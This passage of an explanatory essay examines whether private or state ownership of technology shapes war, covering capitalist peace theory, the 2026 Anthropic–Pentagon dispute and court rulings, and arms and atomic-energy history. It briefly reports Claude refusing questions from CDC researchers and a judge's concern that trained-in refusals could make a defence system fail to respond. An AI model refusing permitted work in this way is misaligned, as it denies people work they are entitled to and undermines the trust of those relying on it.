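Mousseau and colleagues argued for a rival theory, that peace comes from people regularly making contracts with strangers, because those people need reliable courts and benefit when others prosper. In their view, a government can help create such an economy by spending heavily, so peace doesn't depend on private ownership or small government. They measured contracting by the value of life insurance policies per person, since policyholders have to trust the insurer to pay after they die. In their tests, countries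 with high scores had fewer crises with one another, and neither democracy nor open financial markets had a clear effect once the tests included this measure.

Their measure has its own weakness, because they had insurance data for only 64 of 157 countries. They estimated the rest from other economic data and reported a correlation of 0.97 between the method's estimates and the known figures. But that correlation can't show how well the method worked in the countries without data, which they thought were systematically different.

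Gartzke's work on open markets has met more criticism than McDonald's. Mousseau and colleagues found that data on financial openness were missing for 146 of the 285 crisis years they examined between 1966 and 1992. Gartzke left such cases out in 2007, but when he and Joseph Hewitt defended the capitalist peace with a study of crises in 2010, they filled the gaps with zeros. The two methods rest on contradictory assumptions about why the data are missing. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance, argued in 2011 that errors in Gartzke's sample and statistical model had made democracy look unimportant. When he corrected them, democracy still predicted peace. Dafoe was disputing the claim that markets, rather than democracy, explain the peace between democracies, and markets could still have an effect of their own.

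In 2014, Dafoe and Nina Kelsey studied disputes where the signalling mechanism should have been easiest to see, and found little sign that market reactions had kept the peace by revealing which threats were serious.

Alliances also complicate McDonald's argument. During the Cold War, many countries with large private sectors were American allies, while communist countries owned most of their industry and were on the other side. According to the Strauss Center's *McDonald Takes on Democratic Peace Theory* (2015), McDonald later argued that great powers, not democracy, shape the international order and the likelihood of peace. If American power explains why democracies rarely fought one another, it might also explain the peace among countries with private economies. This is an inference from his later argument, but it is a good reason not to treat the link between public property and conflict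 as settled.

### 1914 and the fear of losing trade

The First World War is the standard counterexample to every version of the capitalist peace. Europe's economies traded heavily with one another, and many of its richest people had much to lose. Britain's bankers had a motive to prevent war and access to the government, but they failed. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, recalled that the governor of the Bank of England begged him to keep the country out of the war. Britain entered it a few days after the London Stock Exchange had closed in a financial panic.

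McDonald replied that trade before 1914 had grown despite extensive government constraints on private business. On this view, 1914 was a poor test of free markets, and Russia's state income was part of the problem. The reply has some merit, but it could easily become an excuse, because no country has perfectly free markets and a supporter can always blame a war on whatever restrictions remained.

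Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a country that depends on trade has a reason to stay at peace only if it expects the trade to continue. If it expects a rival to cut it off, dependence becomes a reason to fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans froze its assets and stopped the sales in the summer of 1941. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

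In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) objected that such studies do not explain how expectations about trade follow from objective features of the international system. Without that explanation, it is easy to decide after a war that a country must have been pessimistic about trade. Even so, Copeland's point makes it risky to infer peaceful intentions from today's trade figures.

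### What AI companies would lose in a war

Frontier developers earn most of their money from civilian customers, many of them foreign. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. This suggests that a war could hurt its business, though many consumers pay nothing and large business customers account for more of its revenue. Anthropic's owners might therefore oppose a war, but this is an inference.

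Commerce gives the leading American developers only a weak reason to avoid a war with China, because they have few customers there to lose. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, and one of its executives put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia is an exception because it has Chinese customers. Commerce with Germany or Japan gives American companies a reason to avoid war with those countries, but such a war is unlikely anyway.

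A war over Taiwan is a larger risk to the owners because it would cut off the supply of new chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, has begun making some in Arizona but introduces its newest manufacturing methods in Taiwan first. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output.

But a government-owned developer would have the same exposure, since it would need the same chips. Ownership would change who bears the loss. Private shareholders' holdings would collapse in value, while officials might accept delays in order to win. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a government that owned more of them than its rival might even think that a halt in production would preserve its lead, though this is speculation.

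Angell's argument applies well to TSMC. Its factories depend on thousands of engineers and on machines from the Dutch company ASML that need regular servicing, so an invader would probably capture buildings that soon stopped producing advanced chips. Copeland's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a Chinese government that expects the American limits on chip sales to become permanent has less to lose from a war that stops production for everyone. It could also respond by building its own chip industry, as China is doing.

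### Could AI free a government from its taxpayers?

McDonald's work implies that a government that owned extremely profitable AI might no longer need to persuade people to pay for its wars. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described a broader version of this danger, comparing governments that rely on revenue from AI to governments that rely on revenue from oil and have little reason to invest in their people.

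AI revenue in the United States is far below that level. The federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 financial year, and OpenAI's 2025 sales were about 0.25% of that. To provide even a tenth of federal revenue, state-owned AI would have to pay the Treasury over $500 billion a year, far more than the combined 2025 profits of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft. Proposals for the state to take small stakes in AI companies would raise far less. The Gulf states that invest in AI are already independent of taxpayers because they have oil money, and AI revenue would prolong that independence.

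If AI did become that profitable, private ownership would not be a complete protection either. A government could tax a few very rich AI companies and tax everyone else much less. It would then depend on those companies' owners, who could resist paying for a war that would hurt them but might support one that suited them. McDonald's studies don't show which they would do, because they compared economies in which many owners paid the taxes.

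## Can a private company refuse military use of its AI?

An owner can refuse to supply its AI for a military use it objects to. The refusal reduces military use only if the company keeps to it and the military can't get similar AI elsewhere. Since 2018, Google and OpenAI have both dropped limits they had set on military use. Anthropic kept its limits in 2026, and the Pentagon turned to the company's competitors.

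### Google, OpenAI and Starlink

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the drone-footage programme, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google agreed to let the contract lapse and promised in new AI principles not to design AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy, but Maven continued because Palantir and other companies carried on the work.

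OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or hurt people, and said that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones. Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, when two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Neither company needed outside permission, because a company's managers can change its published principles whenever they choose.

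SpaceX's refusal in Ukraine was more direct, because the company runs the Starlink satellites itself and decides where they provide internet service. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats needed Starlink to steer, but it did not work near Crimea. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk to switch it on, and he refused, saying later that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown of service over part of the front that month, which SpaceX disputed.

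Unlike Google's staff, Musk refused partly because he feared a wider war, including Russian use of nuclear weapons. He seems to have overestimated the danger, since Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with drone boats the following month and Russia responded by suspending a grain export deal for a few days. Governments did not want to depend on his judgement again. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave it a contract to rely on.

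### Anthropic's terms

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, which was mostly undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

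Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They permitted many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development to the list. Anthropic had therefore accepted most levels of military use, and its limit on weapons applied only to the highest, lethal autonomous warfare.

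Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It handed over a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor then ran. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down. Musk could refuse a request on the night of an attack, but Anthropic would not have known that an attack was taking place. Its practical power was over the next model, which it could withhold or train differently.

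In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for military staff. The Pentagon asked for permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two main ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed those two by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

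Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without a human decision. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do. For example, an American agency can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. That mattered less when analysts could study only a few people at a time, but AI could combine such records into a profile of almost everyone. Better models would make this problem worse, even if they removed the objection to autonomous weapons.

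On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

### From Venezuela to the ultimatum

US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and news organisations reported in February that the forces had used Claude in the operation. Michael said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. RedState notes that Anthropic itself put reports in the court record that identified the operation as Maduro's capture.

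What the executive meant is still unclear. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. The court also treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. But the appeals court in Washington later accepted the episode as evidence that Anthropic might claim an operation broke its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

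Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

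Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that his company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

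The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

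### OpenAI and the other substitutes

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The United States started its war with Iran a few hours later.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Pentagon had agreed to principles against mass domestic surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard, relied on existing laws and policies to set limits, and kept its own technical safeguards. After public criticism, it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

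Their accounts are hard to judge without the whole contract. If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted limits close to Anthropic's from a supplier that let the law define them, and the dispute was mainly about who makes the final decision. If Amodei was right, the Pentagon got rid of the limits by changing suppliers.

The Pentagon could also turn to Google and xAI under existing agreements, but changing suppliers took time. The US military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). As of 11 September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart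 System.

Anthropic's refusal therefore left the Pentagon with about seven months of work on a transition, during which it still had Claude. No evidence has emerged that the Pentagon gave up an operation or a weapon because Anthropic withheld permission.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

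In California, Lin heard the case under the adversary law. On 26 March she blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

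In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She gave weight to the timing, since Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and officials first raised a supply-chain risk after the argument had reached the press. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had skipped required steps.

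The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He thought the company's intentions were noble but legally irrelevant. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not as punishment for speech.

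Katsas's strongest practical point was that a supplier that writes its limits into a contract can also train them into the model, and that a commander might discover this only when a defence system failed to respond. His evidence was thin. It included a 2025 incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

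All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so this reading of the law could apply to any of them. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, suggests that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

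Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban, so an aircraft maker can still use Claude to answer questions from airlines. Contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

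Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

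### How much the two limits permit

During the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American attack and counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in US targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have broken the company's limits.

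That answer is consistent with Anthropic's terms, which prohibited weapons that kill without a human decision. The prohibition did not cover a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve, however little time the officer has. In Iran, the Maven Smart System helped process a target about every three minutes, although many people may have been checking targets at once. A limit on full autonomy does little to prevent careless approval, and Anthropic had no way to learn how carefully officers were checking.

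The limit on surveillance was also narrow, because it covered only Americans. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and began offering it for cyber defence. News reports soon indicated that the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, had started to deploy it. At the time, the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court. In May Michael said that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

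Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much stricter. On 20 November he told CNBC that they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". But in RedState's account of the September case, Anthropic had allowed weapons development. He may have been thinking of the company's terms for ordinary commercial customers, which are stricter and could affect defence contractors.

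None of Anthropic's limits concerned whether the United States should go to war. The company did not object to the operation in Venezuela, and the military used Claude against Iran. Keeping AI out of autonomous weapons might prevent some accidental clashes, but it would hardly delay a government that has decided to fight.

### Who should decide which uses are allowed?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that the president and Congress should set military policy, rather than a company executive such as Amodei, because voters can remove them. They also argue that if suppliers could forbid lawful uses, the rules for the armed forces would depend on which company had the best model that year. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objected to a supplier of essential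 technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders wouldn't know what they could rely on.

Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports that concern. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If he reported this correctly, the offer was unworkable, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's executives to approve an exception.

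Anthropic's supporters reply that a seller may choose what to sell, and that refusing a sale does not put Anthropic in command of the army. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argued in the D.C. Circuit that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions on a supplier and that its actions would destabilise markets. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

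These positions are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. The government can decide what its army does while a company decides what to supply, as long as the government responds to a refusal by buying elsewhere. Thayer accepted that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The conflict began when Hegseth tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which would have made its refusal ruinous. The designation that survived in court is a harder case. The Pentagon has a fair reason to keep a model it doesn't trust out of its contractors' weapons, but a public finding of security risk harms the company more than an ordinary decision not to buy.

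A promise to use AI only for "lawful" purposes also restricts the Pentagon less than it implied, because the government sets and interprets some of the rules itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and because it is a department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it. Government lawyers make the initial decisions about which surveillance is legal, often in secret. A statute on military AI would address this problem better than a supplier's terms of service, because Congress is elected and a statute would bind every supplier.

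Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would not have prevented anything the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The two were fighting over the residual right to decide about later uses, which Anthropic wanted to keep.

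### What a lasting refusal needs

A company that refuses military use of its AI has to be willing to lose money. A Pentagon contract is small for a leading developer, and Anthropic could easily afford to lose one. Hegseth's wider ban threatened much more of its revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. Lin's injunction limited that damage and did much to keep the refusal affordable.

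A refusal also has little effect if a competitor will step in. If an army needs only one of four suppliers, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use, independently of the others, the army would still find a willing supplier about 59% of the time. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, it would find one about 94% of the time. Real companies don't decide independently, and one refusal might encourage others, or it might encourage a competitor to take the work, as OpenAI did. Even if every leading developer refused, an army could still run a model with published weights, though probably a weaker one.

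Finally, a company can refuse only if the government cannot force it to comply. American courts gave Anthropic some protection, and it has not had to supply a model without its limits. A Chinese developer would have less protection, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An American company's refusal does little harm to the US military if American competitors immediately supply a replacement, so it is too simple to conclude, as some of the Pentagon's supporters would, that American refusals only help China.

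These conditions are hard to satisfy together. If several companies sell similar models, the government can ignore a refusal, as it largely did with Claude. If one company has something nobody else can supply, its refusal matters, but the government has far more reason to compel it. Mythos shows that a strong model can also improve a company's bargaining position. In April, weeks after Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. But Anthropic wanted the government to use Mythos for defence, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

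### Staff, investors and public benefit status

Staff protests have worked best inside the protesters' own company. Google's managers gave in to protesters in 2018 because they feared losing engineers who could easily find other jobs. Later protests were less successful. In April 2024 Google dismissed around 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel.

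In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic. A protest across several companies could in principle keep the Pentagon from switching suppliers, because it might stop the next supplier as well as the first. But these employees wrote in a personal capacity, and their employers kept their agreements with the Pentagon. To have more effect, the employees would probably have to refuse to do the work, and there would have to be too many of them for the companies to replace.

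Investors have supported both sides. The Nathan Cummings Foundation and other investors with social aims backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. 1789 Capital, a fund associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Most investors seem to have cared less. They bought Anthropic's shares in its record listing in November, while the designation was in force and after the company claimed billions in lost business. This suggests they expected its civilian sales to matter much more, but it doesn't show they approved of its limits.

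Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation makes it a little easier for its directors to refuse military work, but does not require them to. If a shareholder complains about a lost contract, the directors can point to the company's stated purpose, and Anthropic did argue that giving up its limits would betray its founding purpose. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and it signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was expelled.

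Whether a company can refuse military use of its AI depends more on who controls it than on its legal form. At Anthropic, the founders' voting majority would make it hard for outside shareholders to force them to drop the company's limits on military use. The founders could change their own minds, as Google's managers did.

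## What happened when governments owned arms, atomic energy and satellites?

Governments have taken over or shared several technologies with military uses, either to remove private profit from war or because they thought a technology too important to leave to companies. The results are easier to compare if we know who owned each technology, which military uses the founding law or treaty allowed, and who could enforce any limits.

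### The League's objection to private arms makers

The campaign against private arms makers reached international law in January 1920, when the Covenant of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, took effect. In Article 8, League members agreed that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objections". *The Private Manufacture of Arms and its “Evil Effects” under International Law* (Arms Control Law, 2012) contrasts this with the arms trade treaty that UN members were negotiating that year, which contained no warning about private manufacture.

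Article 8 told the League's Council to advise on how to prevent the "evil effects" of private arms manufacture, but did not ban it. The Council also had to consider members that could not make their own weapons. They had reason to fear a ban, because if states owned every arms factory, these members could buy weapons only from foreign governments, which might refuse to sell.

In the early 1920s, a League of Nations commission listed the alleged evils of private arms manufacture, including bribery and the spreading of war scares, but could not decide whether to recommend abolishing it. The League's Council appointed another commission in December 1926 to draft a convention on private manufacture, according to Hansard (1930), the official record of the British Parliament. No such convention came into force.

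Britain was one of the obstacles to abolishing private arms manufacture. It opposed a French proposal to do so at the League of Nations' Disarmament Conference, according to Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour member of Parliament who had worked there (Hansard, 1937). When the conference asked governments about their arms firms, Britain replied that it had none engaged chiefly or largely in that business. Noel-Baker pointed out that arms made up 68.9% of the work of Vickers-Armstrong, one of the largest arms makers in the world.

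### Why Britain rejected a state monopoly

In February 1935 the British government appointed a Royal Commission under Sir John Bankes, a retired judge, to consider banning private arms manufacture and replacing it with a state monopoly. The commissioners unanimously advised against this.

Their main reason was that an arms industry has to grow very quickly in an emergency. *The State and the Arms Industry* (The Spectator, 1936) explained that foreign orders kept spare factories and skilled workers available in peacetime, and that car-engine factories could switch to aircraft engines. A state monopoly with the same reserves would have had to take over a good deal of civilian industry. Sir Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, told the commission that a ban on private manufacture would be "disastrous to Imperial Defence". Britain kept private arms makers partly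 because officials thought they would give the country more weapons in a war.

The commissioners also wrote that they were "not persuaded" that British firms had stirred up war scares, but admitted that they had not investigated the alleged evils in detail. Noel-Baker argued that the evidence, if there was any, would be in the companies' own files, where the Nye Committee had found it in America. The British commission looked at one company's files for a few hours and still found a plan to bribe a foreign head of state with £50,000. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, replied that if Bankes "did not get the evidence, it was because there was no evidence to get", but a few hours with one company's files could hardly show that for the whole industry.

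The commissioners proposed that the government control the arms industry instead of owning it. They wanted a minister in charge of arms supply, state factories able to make every type of weapon, limits on profits, stricter export licences and full nationalisation in wartime. The government rejected most of these proposals. It did agree to end general export licences for military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances, a list that the Liberal member Kingsley Griffith mocked.

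### How France nationalised its arms firms

In May 1936 the Popular Front, a coalition of left-wing parties, won the French election after promising to nationalise the war industries. Chapman's *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (1990) describes support for nationalisation well beyond the left. Veterans' associations saw private arms makers as "merchants of death", and many centre-right politicians accepted nationalisation if it was limited to arms. The Chamber of Deputies passed the nationalisation bill by 484 votes to 85, according to the Auckland Star's *State Control* (1936).

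Édouard Daladier, the defence minister, presented the law as a step towards peace. He told the Senate that France wanted to "let those who want peace show it by following our example", as the Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936) reported. But the government also wanted more weapons, because Germany was rearming. Pierre Cot, the air minister, planned a fleet of 2,400 aircraft by June 1940 and thought France's many small aircraft firms were too inefficient to build it.

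Each ministry used the law differently. The navy took over two minor firms and the war ministry took nine munitions firms. Cot merged about 80% of the airframe industry into five companies, in which the state held two-thirds of the shares. He left most engine makers in private hands because the shares of the largest alone would have cost 231 million francs of his 270 million budget.

Cot did not remove the profit motive either. He put two leading private manufacturers, Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch, in charge of two of the new companies. They kept their design offices and earned a percentage on every aircraft the state built from their prototypes, so they still gained from larger orders. The state also set up an office to both promote and approve aircraft exports.

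Chapman reports that deliveries to the French air force fell from 569 aircraft in 1936 to 418 in 1937, when Germany was building about six times as many. The reorganisation disrupted work, but he thinks the main problems were old equipment, late deliveries of parts and, above all, a shortage of money. In 1937 the French air force received a sixth of France's defence budget, while the British air force received a third of Britain's. The new companies became more useful once the government paid for large orders in 1938 and 1939.

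Nationalisation helped France rearm, though too late, and it's hard to find any effect on the decision to go to war. France had nationalised much of its arms industry and Britain had decided not to, yet both declared war on Germany on the same day in September 1939, after Germany invaded Poland.

### Civilian ownership of the American bomb

The US government owned the atomic bomb from the beginning. During the Second World War, the Army directed the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb in government-owned plants that companies and universities ran under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Senator Nye's committee had questioned DuPont's executives in 1934, and they did not want to be called merchants of death again.

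After the war, Congress had to decide who would take over atomic energy from the Army. The War Department supported the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have let serving officers run the new agency and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against the bill in Washington. They feared that military control would stifle research and ruin the chances of an international agreement. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. After news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, senators strengthened the armed forces' role in McMahon's bill before passing it.

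The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a five-member Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and of every plant able to produce enough of it for a weapon. The Act made private ownership of either illegal. It allowed military use of atomic energy, and ranked public welfare, free competition and world peace below the "paramount objective" of defence and security.

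The armed forces kept several ways to influence the Atomic Energy Commission. An officer had to head its military division, and a Military Liaison Committee could challenge anything the Commission did or failed to do. If the secretary of war or of the navy agreed with the committee, he could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes a clause that also let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. In its first report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) described arrangements to keep "essentially military" operations under military jurisdiction.

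In 1949 the Commission had an opportunity to restrain the government. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and some officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Commission's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed a crash programme. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. The Commission's plants then produced the material for the new weapons.

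The United States had 9 nuclear warheads in 1946 and 18,638 in 1960, according to figures the government later declassified. The number doubled about every 15 months on average. The Commission gradually lost physical custody of the finished weapons. In 1948 Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces, but by 1960 the armed forces held most of them.

The build-up shows that a government can exclude private owners from an industry, put civilians in charge and still use the industry mainly for weapons. In this case, the civilians worked for the same president as the generals. These figures don't show that state ownership caused the build-up, because the Soviet test and the Korean War gave the US government strong reasons to make more bombs, and it would probably have ordered them from private owners if it had needed to.

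The effect of government ownership on the risk of war is much harder to judge. The United States fought in Korea without using nuclear weapons, and it never fought the Soviet Union directly. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have made leaders more cautious, regardless of who owned the bomb factories.

### The plan for an international owner

Before Congress passed the Act, the State Department had proposed a far more ambitious plan, to put atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee on the subject. Lilienthal, who was then running a government power company, chaired the committee's panel of advisers, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Their report, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, appeared in March 1946.

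The advisers started from the fact that a country making nuclear fuel for power stations would be most of the way to a bomb. If countries only promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to watch large national plants that were allowed to hold dangerous material. They would have to guess whether a missing kilogram of plutonium was a measuring error or the beginning of a weapon.

The report proposed that an international authority own or control the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Inspectors would have a much simpler job, because any nationally owned enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The advisers also thought the authority would attract better scientists if it did research and ran plants than if it only policed the work of others.

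A government might still seize the plants on its territory. The advisers therefore wanted to spread plants among countries, so that a seizure would serve as a warning to other governments, which would still have plants of their own. They hoped this would give those governments about a year to respond before the seizing country had a significant number of bombs.

In the other cases in this history, ownership mainly affected who ran a technology or profited from it. Acheson's advisers wanted to use ownership to make cheating easier to recognise. This would also have addressed a commitment problem, since no country would have had to trust a rival's promise about how that rival would use its plants.

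### How Baruch changed the plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but was less insistent that it own uranium mines, as long as it controlled them. He added "swift and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

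The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out the controls. This would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

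In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the negotiations produced no agreement.

Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto had made a Soviet refusal more likely. They were probably right, but the original report might well have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign officials manage mines and factories inside the Soviet Union. It didn't help that the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, and that on 1 August Truman signed the law creating a national monopoly.

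### CERN's ban on military work

CERN shows that governments can share a laboratory and keep it out of weapons work. Twelve European countries signed its convention in 1953, and it took effect in 1954. The convention states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

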